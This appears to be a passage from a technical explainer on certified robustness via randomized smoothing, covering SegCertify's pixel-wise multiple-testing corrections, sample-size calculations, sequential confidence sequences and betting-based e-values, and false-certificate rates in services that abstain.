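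The last step controls the family-wise error rate, here the probability of at least one false certificate anywhere in the image. The Bonferroni correction certifies a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its threshold.

Holm's limits can safely loosen because only pixels that do not qualify can receive false certificates. Suppose there are m such pixels. When the procedure reaches the first of them, all m are still untested, so the limit is at most α/m. By the union bound, the chance that any of their p-values falls below α/m is at most α. Like Bonferroni, Holm remains valid when the errors are dependent, which matters here because all the pixels share the same noise.

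With probability at least 1 − α, every certified pixel keeps its majority class under every perturbation shorter than R. A second run on the perturbed image may still abstain on a certified pixel, just as PREDICT can near the edge of a certified region. Fischer and colleagues word their theorem slightly more strongly, as if the thresholded answer could not change.

### How many votes a pixel needs

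For a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, a pixel passes the Bonferroni correction only if its p-value is at most 0.001/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-value is lowest when all n copies agree, and is then τⁿ. With τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, this is 3 × 10⁻¹³, well under the limit. With τ = 0.95 and 100 copies, it is 0.006, more than ten million times the limit, so no pixel could pass, however stable its label. Fischer and colleagues therefore use 500 copies for τ = 0.95, which lowers the minimum p-value to 7 × 10⁻¹².

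The same calculation explains why, in one of their plots, certified accuracy with 300 copies declines gently as τ rises to 0.92 and then collapses. At 0.92, a pixel can still pass if one copy disagrees. At 0.93, all the copies have to agree, and above about 0.931 the pixel fails even if they do. Holm can't prevent this, because its first limit is the same as Bonferroni's.

At τ = 0.75 with 100 copies, the Bonferroni correction requires at least 98 votes. A pixel whose true probability is 0.95 is well above the threshold, but it gets enough votes in only about 12% of runs, and SegCertify abstains on it in the rest. With so few copies, correcting for two million claims causes many abstentions but leaves the radius at its preset value.

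Holm usually lowers the requirement by a single vote. A pixel with 97 votes has a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which passes once fewer than about 474,000 pixels remain, or after 77% of the image has passed. A pixel with 96 votes passes only after 97% has passed. This fits the small gain Fischer and colleagues measured. In their Cityscapes tests at a single image scale, switching from Holm to Bonferroni raised the share of abstentions by at most 0.31 percentage points. In the test where SegCertify abstained on 40% of pixels, the difference was only 0.01 points because too few pixels passed for the limit to loosen much. Averaging the network's output over several image scales raised the gain to 1.7 points. Holm adds only about 0.1 seconds per image, so there is little reason not to use it.

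Fischer and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 components, two classes and 100 samples, in which one component was five times as error-prone as the others. Joint classification failed almost as soon as there were any errors. Separate certification worked until the bad component became too unstable, then certified nothing. SegCertify kept certifying the stable components, but it lost some of them as their error rate rose towards 10%. The researchers attribute these losses mainly to wrong guesses in the first batch. That seems unlikely, because a class with a 90% probability practically never loses a majority vote among 100 samples. The second batch was probably too small, since the Bonferroni correction required 93 votes there and a component with a 10% error rate reaches 93 only about one time in five. With 1,000 samples in each batch, the problem disappeared.

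### Results on street scenes

The main tests used 100 Cityscapes images and HrNetV2, a segmentation network that Fischer and colleagues retrained on images with added noise. For the results in the table, the images were reduced to half their width and height before segmentation. The labels were then scaled back up, so certification still covered all 2.1 million pixels in each image.

| System | Certified radius | Pixels correct | Pixels abstained on | Seconds per image |
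|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 96% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Noise-trained network, without smoothing | none | 89% | 0% | 0.39 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, 100 copies | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95, 500 copies | 0.41 | 86% | 9% | 229 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50, τ = 0.95, 500 copies | 0.82 | 82% | 16% | 229 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from training on noise, which lowers accuracy by seven points. Certification at radius 0.17 lowers it by only one more, even though SegCertify abstains on 6% of pixels. The abstentions fall mostly where the network would have been wrong anyway, or on classes that the benchmark ignores. Certification takes nearly 200 times as long as running the ordinary network, even for the smallest radius. Computing the p-values takes about 30 of the 76 seconds.

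Shrinking the images also removes some of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, SegCertify labelled 86% of pixels correctly at half scale but only 34% at full scale, where it abstained on 40%. On Pascal Context, a harder benchmark with 59 classes, the ordinary network labelled 74% of pixels correctly at half scale and SegCertify 48% at radius 0.17. The noise-trained network without smoothing labelled 47% correctly, so certification was again not the main source of the loss.

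### Allowing a few false pixels

An operator may tolerate a few false certificates. The k-family-wise error rate is the probability of k or more false certificates in the group, and the ordinary family-wise rate is the case k = 1. The simplest way to control the k-family-wise rate is to raise the limit for each pixel from α/N to kα/N. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, so the probability of k or more is at most α, because a higher probability would push the expected number above kα. Fischer and colleagues use a stepwise version by Lehmann and Romano, which loosens the limits in the same way as Holm's method.

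In their simulation with a million components, tolerating just one error greatly increased the number of certified components. The benefit varies by setting because votes are whole numbers, so tolerating more errors helps only if it lowers the required count. For a Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, tolerating one false pixel leaves the simple rule's requirement at 98 votes, while tolerating 2,097, or 0.1% of the image, lowers it to 94.

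The tolerated errors can cluster in one part of the image, because neighbouring pixels are subject to the same noise and tend to get similar labels. A block of 2,097 pixels measures about 46 by 46, enough to cover a distant pedestrian. A tolerance of this size may suit a survey of tree cover, but it is hard to justify for a car.

Fischer and colleagues mention a weaker option, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false certificates among those issued. They do not use it because they consider it too relaxed for certified robustness.

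### Later methods

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) later sought to reduce abstentions in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. They observed that unstable pixels often switch between related classes, such as car and truck, so their method certifies these pixels under a broader label, such as vehicle. It uses the first batch of noisy copies to choose how broad each pixel's label should be. If that label is vehicle, votes for car, truck and bus in the second batch all count towards it. The family-wise guarantee still holds because the second batch plays no part in choosing the labels. On 100 Cityscapes images, abstentions fell from 7.3% to 5.2% of all pixels, and from 19.3% to 13.7% at the boundaries between objects. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, they fell from 21.7% to 14.2%.

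SegCertify also treats each pixel as if an attacker could aim the entire perturbation at it, although a real attacker has to choose one perturbed image for all the pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* uses this constraint for networks that label each pixel mainly from its surroundings. It adds little noise near the pixels it is certifying and more noise further away. The resulting certificates show how much perturbation each part of the image can withstand, and an optimisation program then finds the largest number of pixels that one perturbation could change. In one test on everyday photographs, counting the certificates pixel by pixel gave no robust pixels beyond a radius of 0.45, while the joint calculation gave some up to 1.15.

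However, the extra noise distributions take a lot of computation. The test divided each image into 15 regions and needed 153,600 noisy copies in total. With the same number of copies, SegCertify did better at most levels of accuracy.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling. Like the deterministic classifiers in *LipNeXt*, their network has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change. One run gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change each pixel. Since a single perturbation has to cause all the changes, the squares of these bounds add up. The program sorts the pixels from most to least fragile and counts how many squares it can add before the total exceeds the square of the allowed radius.

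The method takes about 0.1 seconds for a 1,024 × 1,024 Cityscapes image. At radius 0.17, it certified 77.3% of pixels as correct. SegCertify certified 84.8%, using 120 copies and about 63 seconds per image. At radius 0.1, the gap was 1.3 percentage points. The method also has no failure level to divide among pixels or images.

A third approach replaces the worst-case claim with a probabilistic one. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) use conformal inference, which uses earlier results to predict the range of a new result drawn in the same way. They randomly perturb an image many times and each time record only the largest deviation among all the network's outputs. Because that number bounds the deviation at every pixel, the method needs no correction for two million tests.

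On Cityscapes, conformal inference left less than 0.1% of pixels uncertified at radii where SegCertify abstained on 7% to 39%. But its certificates provide the other kind of probabilistic robustness. With 99.7% confidence, the certified pixels all keep their labels under at least 99% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the allowed region. SegCertify certifies a different property, so the percentages don't show that conformal inference is better at certifying that property.

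Researchers have also applied SegCertify's construction to other outputs. Fischer and colleagues themselves used it to certify which part of a three-dimensional object each point belongs to, with 2,048 points per object. With 1,000 noisy copies, their best model labelled 78% of points correctly, compared with 86% without smoothing, and abstained on 16%. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same theorem to certify, pixel by pixel, explanations of a model's decisions.

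### Choosing the group

SegCertify's failure level applies to each image separately. If a service segments a million images at α = 0.001, the expected number of images with at least one false pixel certificate is at most 1,000. The guarantee doesn't limit how many false certificates such an image contains.

The operator can extend the guarantee to all million images by running each at α = 10⁻⁹, which leaves 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each pixel. The usual 100 copies are then too few even at τ = 0.75. The following worked figures show the smallest number of copies with which a unanimous pixel can pass, if the chance of any false certificate in the whole group is to stay at or below 0.1%:

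| Threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | One pixel | One image | A million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 | 123 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 66 | 204 | 335 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 | 688 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 | 3,511 |

Extending the guarantee from one image to a million takes only about 64% more copies. The service needs somewhat more than these minimums to also certify pixels with a few dissenting votes, but anyone with enough compute to run SegCertify can provide the wider guarantee.

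The right group depends on where a false certificate would do harm, which the mathematics can't determine. Suppose a hospital segments a scan with 300 slices and certifies each slice at α = 0.001 with fresh noise. The chance of a false pixel somewhere in the scan can be as high as 26%. If a doctor makes one decision from the whole scan, the scan is a more sensible group than the slice, and each slice should be certified at about α = 0.0000033 to keep the whole scan at 0.001. Similarly, if a car acts on a sequence of frames at ten frames a second, a level of 0.001 per frame would allow an average of 36 flawed frames an hour.

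The operator should also fix the group before seeing the results. The family-wise guarantee covers all the certified pixels in an image at once, so people can choose among them afterwards. A route planner, for example, can use only the pixels labelled as road, and the chance that any of their certificates is false is still at most 0.1%. The per-image guarantee doesn't carry over to images selected from a larger collection. If a service certifies each image at the 0.1% level and sends only one in a thousand for review, all the images with false certificates could be among those sent.

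An average over a large group can also hide poor results for a small but important part of it. Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% of all pixels as correct at radius 0.1. They measured the class "person" separately, by the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area. That share was 47.4% without an attack and 3.8% in the certified worst case at the same radius. The true worst case may be better, since the bound is pessimistic, but an operator who cares about pedestrians can't rely on the 81.8%.

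A larger group makes each certificate harder to issue when its members share a budget for sampling errors, but it can strengthen a guarantee when they share an attacker's budget. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who corrupt some of the examples used to adapt a model. Certifying each test input separately assumes that the attacker can use the full budget against every one of them. But the attacker must use the same corrupted examples against all the inputs, so certifying them together can give a tighter bound on accuracy. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates a similar bound for a group of models that vote after training on separate parts of the data.

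## Sampling only until the answer is clear

SegCertify needs only a few hundred noisy copies because it fixes the radius first and then tests only whether each pixel's class is probable enough. A classification service that promises a preset radius r can do the same for whole images by testing whether the guessed class has a probability above Φ(r/σ). CERTIFY draws 100,000 copies of every image, although a few dozen would be enough to settle this test for many of them.

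Voráček describes two problems with fixing the sample size in advance. If it is set at 100,000, the first ten samples may already show that the radius can't be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. Or all 100,000 may be inconclusive, and the operator can't then run a second test on a larger sample because the first used up all of α.

### Why one cannot look and then continue

To see the problem, suppose an engineer wants to know only whether the guessed class has more than half of the probability, with α = 0.001. Ten unanimous votes are enough, since a class with exactly half would get them with probability 1/1,024, or 0.00098. If the votes are not unanimous, the engineer draws ten more and applies the usual test to all twenty, which requires 18 votes. A class with exactly half passes that test with probability 0.00020.

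Each test is safe on its own, but the engineer certifies if either one passes. For a class with exactly half of the probability, this happens with probability 0.00112, which is above α.

Testing twice raises the chance of a false pass only a little, but testing many times raises it a lot. If the engineer repeats the usual test after every sample from the 10th to the 100,000th, the chance of a false pass is between 3% and 4%, according to a standard approximation for random walks. With no limit on the number of samples, a false pass is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the vote share will eventually rise above its true value by any chosen number of standard errors, and the engineer stops when it does.

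*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, warns that guarantees that assume a planned stopping rule no longer hold if a team watches the running result and stops when it likes what it sees. This mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory.

### Stages planned in advance

One repair is to decide beforehand when to check the results and divide α among the checks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) do this in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, using up to four stages for a preset radius. After choosing the class, their procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the image. It certifies the image if the lower bound, computed at α/4, is high enough for the radius, and abstains if an upper bound shows that further sampling would be futile. Otherwise it moves on to 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000, and abstains if the last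 stage also fails. By the union bound, the chance of a false certificate over all four stages is at most α.

The last stage uses more than the usual 100,000 samples to make up for dividing α. The required sample size grows with ln(1/α), and raising 1/α from 1,000 to 4,000 makes that logarithm 1.2 times as large.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, and with a network trained to answer consistently under noise, the first 100 copies were enough to decide 85% of the images at radius 0.25, and the procedure used 34 times fewer samples than CERTIFY on average. At radius 0.75, it used 5.3 times fewer. At the stricter level, a unanimous vote supports a radius of only 0.35 with 100 copies and 0.60 with 1,000, so the first two stages could reject images at radius 0.75 but not certify them. About 59% of images went on to the third stage or beyond.

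The procedure also discards the votes from earlier stages. It need not, because the union bound holds even when the stages share samples.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for certifying large radii instead of giving a yes or no. The method draws a small first batch of samples to get a rough interval for the class probability. A precomputed table then gives the smallest sample size that should reduce the radius by no more than a chosen amount, such as 0.05, compared with the full sample size. On ImageNet with σ = 1, this cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when the same total time was spent on an equal number of samples for every image.

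However, the failure level of 0.001 is unproven for the algorithm as printed, which counts the first batch again in the final bound and computes that bound at the full α. The sample size therefore depends on votes that the bound reuses, while the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes a size chosen without looking at them. The effect is probably slight when the first batch is a small part of the total. Computing the final bound from the later samples alone would restore the guarantee.

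### Checks at doubling sample counts

Voráček replaces the single confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval at every sample count. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true probability at once. An operator can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop for any reason, even because the latest interval looks favourable.

The first of Voráček's two constructions extends the idea of planned stages to an unlimited number of them. It computes a new interval whenever the sample count reaches a power of two, and keeps every earlier vote. The K-th check gets a failure level of α/(K(K + 1)):

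| Check K | Sample count | Share of α | Total share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/20 | 4/5 |
| 17 | 65,536 | 1/306 | 17/18 |

The Kth check's share of α is 1/(K(K + 1)), which equals 1/K − 1/(K + 1). When the shares are added, the subtracted term in each cancels the first term of the next, so the total after K checks is 1 − 1/(K + 1). This total approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however long the sampling goes on, so by the union bound the total failure probability is at most α. The procedure applies this schedule to a lower and an upper bound, so a false certificate and a false refusal each have a probability of at most α.

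Between checks, the operator keeps using the latest interval. It is always based on at least half of the samples drawn so far, so it is wider than a fresh interval by at most a constant factor. In exchange, the number of checks stays small. An operator could compute a new interval after every sample by using the shares 1/(t(t + 1)), but the 100,000th interval would then add ln(10¹⁰), or 23, to the ln(1/α) term that governs its width. With doubling, the 17th check adds ln(306), or 5.7.

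Up to a constant, the width after t samples is

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t).

No method can improve on the ln ln t term by more than a constant factor. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the vote share differs from the true probability by about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln t / t) infinitely often, so intervals that shrank faster would eventually miss the true probability.

As the table shows, this simple schedule wastes half of α on a check after one vote, which can't settle anything at α = 0.001. For the experiments, Voráček increased the sample count by only 10% between checks and gave the K-th check a share of 5/((K + 4)(K + 5)). These shares also sum to 1, but the first check gets only a sixth of α.

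### Betting against a probability

The other construction needs no schedule. Take one candidate value p for the class's probability under noise, and imagine a gambler who bets on each vote before seeing it. A winning stake on the guessed class returns 1/p times the amount staked, and a winning stake on any other class returns 1/(1 − p) times the amount. These odds are fair if p is the true probability. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes all of it, a share q on the guessed class and 1 − q on the rest. A vote for the guessed class multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is correct, the average multiplier is

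p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q the gambler chooses.

Growing rich in a game that would be fair if p were correct is therefore evidence against p. Ville's inequality limits how likely this is in a fair game: a gambler who starts with 1 and never borrows has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1,000. Stopping can't raise the average wealth above 1, so the probability of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Because the bound covers the entire run, the procedure can check the wealth after every sample and permanently reject p once the wealth in its game reaches 1/α.

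To make the wealth grow as fast as possible, the gambler should set q equal to the true probability. Since nobody knows it, Voráček uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate. After H votes for the guessed class among t samples, the next stake is

q = (H + ½)/(t + 1).

The added half keeps some of the gambler's money on both outcomes. The plain vote share H/t equals 1 after a single vote for the guessed class, so a gambler using it would stake everything on that class and lose it all at the first vote for a different one.

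In principle the procedure has to play a separate game for every p between 0 and 1. In practice one run is enough, because the stakes don't depend on p. Let Q be the product of the shares that the gambler placed on the outcomes that occurred. The wealth in the game for p is then

W(p) = Q / (p^H × (1 − p)^(t − H)).

The logarithm of this expression is a convex function of p, with its lowest point at the vote share H/t. The values of p that keep the expression below 1/α therefore form a single interval around the vote share, and a binary search on each side finds the ends. The interval's width is at most of order √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t). This bound is worse in the long run than the doubling construction's, because ln t outgrows ln ln t, but its constant factors are favourable at the sample counts that matter in practice.

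#### A run by hand

The engineer from earlier wants to know whether the guessed class has more than half of the probability, so the game has p = 0.5. Each vote for the class multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2q, and each vote against it multiplies the wealth by 2(1 − q). At α = 0.001, the wealth has to reach 1,000. In this example, the third vote goes against the class and all the others are for it.

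| Sample | Vote | Share staked on the class | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | for | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 3 | against | 0.833 | 0.50 |
| 4 | for | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 5 | for | 0.700 | 0.88 |
| 6 | for | 0.750 | 1.31 |
| 10 | for | 0.850 | 9.50 |
| 15 | for | 0.900 | 163 |
| 18 | for | 0.917 | 989 |
| 19 | for | 0.921 | 1,822 |

The gambler loses two-thirds of the wealth on the single vote against the class and takes four more samples to recover. After the 19th sample the procedure rejects 0.5, and sampling can stop. The same votes give a wealth of about 84,000 in the game for 0.4 but 86 in the game for 0.6, so the lower end of the interval now lies just above one half.

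A test planned for exactly 14 samples could also have passed with one vote against. If the votes are unanimous, a betting test needs 13 samples, while a test with a planned sample size needs 10. The betting test needs more because it allows stopping at any point.

The wealth at a given count does not depend on the order of the votes. Voráček uses this to tabulate the smallest passing vote count for every sample size up to N, in at most 2N short steps. A live service then only has to compare each new count with a stored number.

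#### Other bets

Recent work usually calls such wealth an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies the idea to robots whose controllers rely on an imperfect model. In one example, the hypothesis is that the robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted at least 10% of the time. After each step, a cautious bet multiplies the wealth by 0.55 if this happens and by 1.05 otherwise. At an error level of 5%, 62 steps in a row without this happening are enough to reject the hypothesis.

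The largest allowed bet would multiply the wealth by 1.11 each time and reach the target in 29 steps, but a single event would reduce the wealth to zero. Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, Trakas and colleagues average over gamblers with different stakes. The steps are not independent, because each depends on where the controller has already taken the robot. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the average multiplier at each step is at most 1 given everything that came before.

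*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) uses a related betting bound from earlier work for classifiers that return scores instead of a single class.

### How many samples this saves

Voráček compared both constructions with the four-stage method on CIFAR-10, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is robust at a preset radius, first for one network and then for a retrained copy.

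| Network | Radius | Four stages | Growing checks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| Original | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| Original | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

At radius 0.5, betting used 3.7 times fewer samples than the four-stage method with the original network, and 1.9 times fewer with the retrained one. Much of the advantage comes from easy images. When the votes are unanimous, betting can certify radius 0.5 after 25 samples, while the four-stage method always draws at least 100. If those 100 don't settle an image, the four-stage method draws another 1,000, even if 20 more would have been enough.

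Retraining the same kind of network raised the betting figure at radius 0.5 from 531 to 2,206, a larger effect than the choice of statistical method, so an operator can't assume the figure of 531 will hold for another model. The time savings were smaller than the sample savings. At radius 0.5, with the original network, the average time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds.

Betting beats planned checks by a modest margin in most of these tests, and a later comparison gave a similar result. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a neural network still gives the same answers after a compiler has rewritten it for faster hardware. It also runs radius searches that measure how often random noise changes a compiled model's answer. This kind of probabilistic robustness allows rare harmful perturbations, so the results are not smoothing certificates, but the statistical task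 is the same.

One version of their test computes a Clopper–Pearson interval after every draw and divides the error level evenly among the possible checks, about 22,100 at their usual settings. The other uses a confidence sequence equivalent to Voráček's betting method. Across four settings, the betting version needed only 9% to 14% fewer draws, because dividing the error level makes the sample size grow only logarithmically with the number of checks. PROVERO, an older method that divides its error level among a family of separate fixed-size tests, needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as these two versions and gives a weaker guarantee.

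#### Small budgets

The choice of inequality matters most when samples are scarce. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples a language model's answers to the same question to find the most frequent one. It derives a stopping rule whose error guarantee holds whenever sampling stops. At a 5% error level, however, the rule can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if all the answers agree, so it saves no samples when the budget is 20 per question.

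The delay comes from the inequality behind that particular rule. A gambler who takes the first answer as the guess and bets on the later ones against p = 0.5 reaches a wealth of 26.8 after seven agreeing answers. This exceeds the threshold of 20, so eight samples are enough to show that the answer has a majority. Unlike the paper's rule, this test doesn't help when the most frequent answer has probability below one half.

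### A stricter level for a million queries

A confidence sequence keeps the chance of error on a single query at most α, even if the service checks the results after every sample. It does not correct for the number of queries, so a service that wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate among a million queries still has to run each one at α = 10⁻⁹.

The cost follows from a result about the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It is the best possible sequential test between two known probabilities. If the true probability is q and the threshold is p₀, the expected number of samples is roughly

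ln(1/α) / D, with D = q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀)).

D measures how easily the samples distinguish q from p₀. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses this formula to estimate that a test needs about 58 sessions to tell an agent with 95% reliability from one with 85%, at a 5% error level. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a fixed sample size of 184. The comparison somewhat overstates the sequential test's advantage, because 184 sessions are enough to measure the reliability to within 0.1, whatever its value.

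Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ triples ln(1/α) and leaves D unchanged. By this estimate, the average number of samples at radius 0.5 rises from 531 to about 1,600. A million queries then take 1.6 billion runs of the base classifier. CERTIFY with its standard settings takes 100 billion, and its allowed failure probability for each query is a million times higher. At three times the measured 0.05 seconds per image, a million of the small CIFAR-10 images would take about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

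The number of samples probably rises by less than a factor of three. The part of the betting method's overhead that grows with ln t doesn't depend on α, so the minimum for a unanimous image rises only from 25 samples to 64. Only the lower bound can produce a false certificate, so the operator can keep α at 10⁻³ for the upper bound, where an error only makes the service refuse a robust image. Images that fail the test then need no more samples than before.

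These methods reduce the sampling, but Park and colleagues observe that all such methods still require noisy runs of the base model for every query.

### Images near the threshold

The distribution behind these averages is very uneven. If σ equals the preset radius, the threshold is 0.8413. Wald's formula then gives the following expected sample sizes for a hypothetical test that is given the true probability, and practical methods need more samples.

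| True class probability | Samples at α = 10⁻³ | Samples at α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 360 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 1,430 |
| 0.86 | 5,100 | 15,400 |
| 0.85 | 24,000 | 73,000 |
| 0.842 | 4.3 million | 12.9 million |

Halving the distance between the true probability and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. If the two are equal, a valid procedure will most likely never stop, since any decision would risk an error. Every service therefore needs a cap on the number of samples and has to abstain when a query reaches it. The cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the intervals are valid at every sample count.

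Near the threshold, a confidence sequence capped at 100,000 samples is less powerful than CERTIFY. For this radius, CERTIFY needs about 84,490 votes out of 100,000, while the betting method needs about 84,720 if it reaches the cap. CERTIFY would therefore certify some images in that narrow range on which the betting method would abstain.

How often sampling reaches the cap depends on the traffic. Li and colleagues' method includes the cap and can return yes, no or neither. In 840 checks of whether compiling a model changes its answers on more than one in a thousand noisy copies, the method returned yes 817 times, no 4 times and neither 19 times. The undecided cases were concentrated near the threshold. An attacker can create many more of them with the blending search described earlier, and those inputs run to the cap every time. An operator who buys hardware for an average of 1,600 samples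 per query could then need 100,000 for each of the attacker's queries, so the cap also has to be low enough for the hardware to handle.

### When the largest radius is the goal

Stopping early makes sense only when more samples won't change the answer. A radius keeps growing as the interval narrows, so a user who wants the largest radius always gains from further sampling. For that user, a confidence sequence only gives a slightly weaker interval. With 100,000 unanimous votes, CERTIFY's interval supports a radius of 3.81σ, the betting interval supports 3.65σ, and the plain doubling construction, which last checked at 65,536 samples, supports 3.55σ.

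An operator can stop sampling when the remaining gain is too small to matter. Chen and colleagues' method aims to do this, and a confidence sequence does it with a proper guarantee by sampling until the gap between the lower and upper bounds is small enough. Voráček tried this on the original CIFAR-10 network. Narrowing the gap to 0.03 took about 21,000 samples with either construction, and narrowing it to 0.01 took nearly 200,000. The four-stage method needed 81,000 and 769,000 samples, respectively. Naming a radius in advance takes far fewer samples than even the lowest of these figures.

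One way to find the largest radius is to run a series of yes-or-no tests, but the errors accumulate if each test has its own samples and error level. Li and colleagues search this way because each radius in their problem requires a different distribution of noise. At an error level of 1% per test, their searches, which take at most 22 to 32 tests, guarantee only 68% to 78% overall confidence. Dividing the 1% among the tests restores 99% overall confidence, takes about 1.5 times as many samples and changes the radius by less than 1%.

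Smoothing with a fixed σ avoids this problem because all radii depend on the same class probability, so a single confidence sequence can be used to test every radius at once. A service could, for example, offer a short list of radii and report the largest one that the current lower bound supports.

#### Bounding the runner-up as well

The simple radius formula fails when no class has more than half the probability, even if one is well ahead of the rest. Voráček suggests running two confidence sequences, one for the leading class and one for whichever other class has the most votes, and dividing α between them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, adding a bound on the runner-up raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

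*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* objects to this division, arguing that the classes' vote counts depend on one another and that α has to cover every class, or at least every group of classes under comparison. The objection is sound if the same samples decide which class is leading, since any class might then get a lucky count. If a separate first batch of samples has fixed the leading class, as in CERTIFY, Voráček's reasoning seems to hold. Only one class is the true runner-up, and the rival with the most votes has at least as many as that class, so its upper bound is at least as high. An operator can avoid the dispute by using the simple formula, which needs only one bound.

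### The randomised interval

Voráček's randomised Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for the fact that votes come in whole numbers, and it fails with probability exactly α. The ordinary bound uses the probability of a count of k or higher. The randomised version draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the probability of exactly k by w. For a unanimous vote, this changes the lower bound from α^(1/n) to (α/w)^(1/n), which is higher for every w below 1.

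The gain is largest in small samples. With 100 unanimous votes, the typical radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ, and with 100,000 it rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Voráček proves that no valid interval for such counts is better at excluding probabilities below the true one.

For a service with a million queries, this efficiency can bring more failures. The ordinary interval can't fail when the true probability is above 0.99993, which may be the case for many images in real traffic, but the randomised interval fails on those images at the full rate of one in a thousand. Whenever w is below α, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 1 and therefore an infinite radius, which is false for any classifier that ever changes its answer. If the votes on all million images were unanimous, about 1,000 images would receive such a certificate.

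Reporting only a preset radius removes this danger, because the certificate is then correct for every image whose true probability is above the threshold. The operator also has to draw w once per query and keep it, because redrawing until the radius improves would be another way of looking repeatedly at the same α.

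## A service that abstains and never stops

A service that certifies a preset radius answers each query with a certificate or an abstention, and its users rely only on the certificates. The failure level α bounds the probability that any given query produces a false certificate, but the share of issued certificates that are false can be far higher.

Suppose two services each run a million queries at α = 0.001 and certify a robust input 90% of the time (the power of the test). An input is robust if the smoothed classifier keeps its answer throughout the preset radius. One service receives 100,000 robust inputs and the other receives 1,000.

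| | 100,000 robust inputs | 1,000 robust inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True certificates | 90,000 | 900 |
| False certificates, at most | 900 | 999 |
| Certificates issued | 90,900 | 1,899 |
| False share, at most | 1.0% | 52.6% |

Both services give the same guarantee per query, and their limits on false certificates are almost equal. The share of issued certificates that are false differs because of abstention. Only inputs that aren't robust can get false certificates, and at least 99.9% of those inputs end in an abstention, which doesn't count as an issued certificate. The few others get false certificates. The second service issues hardly any true certificates, so false ones make up a larger share of its total.

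If a fraction π of the inputs is robust and the power is β, the false share can reach

(1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + πβ).

At these settings it passes one half once fewer than about one input in 900 is robust.

These figures are limits for the worst traffic. If the second service had only the 0.6 false certificates estimated earlier for evenly spread traffic, its false share would be below 0.1%.

An attacker can shift the mix in two ways. One is to add inputs that lie just under the threshold. Raising the first service's false share to one half this way takes about 89 million extra queries. All the additional false certificates go to the attacker, and the honest customers' false share stays at 1% or less. Whether the attacker's false certificates matter depends on who relies on them, such as a third party who is shown one.

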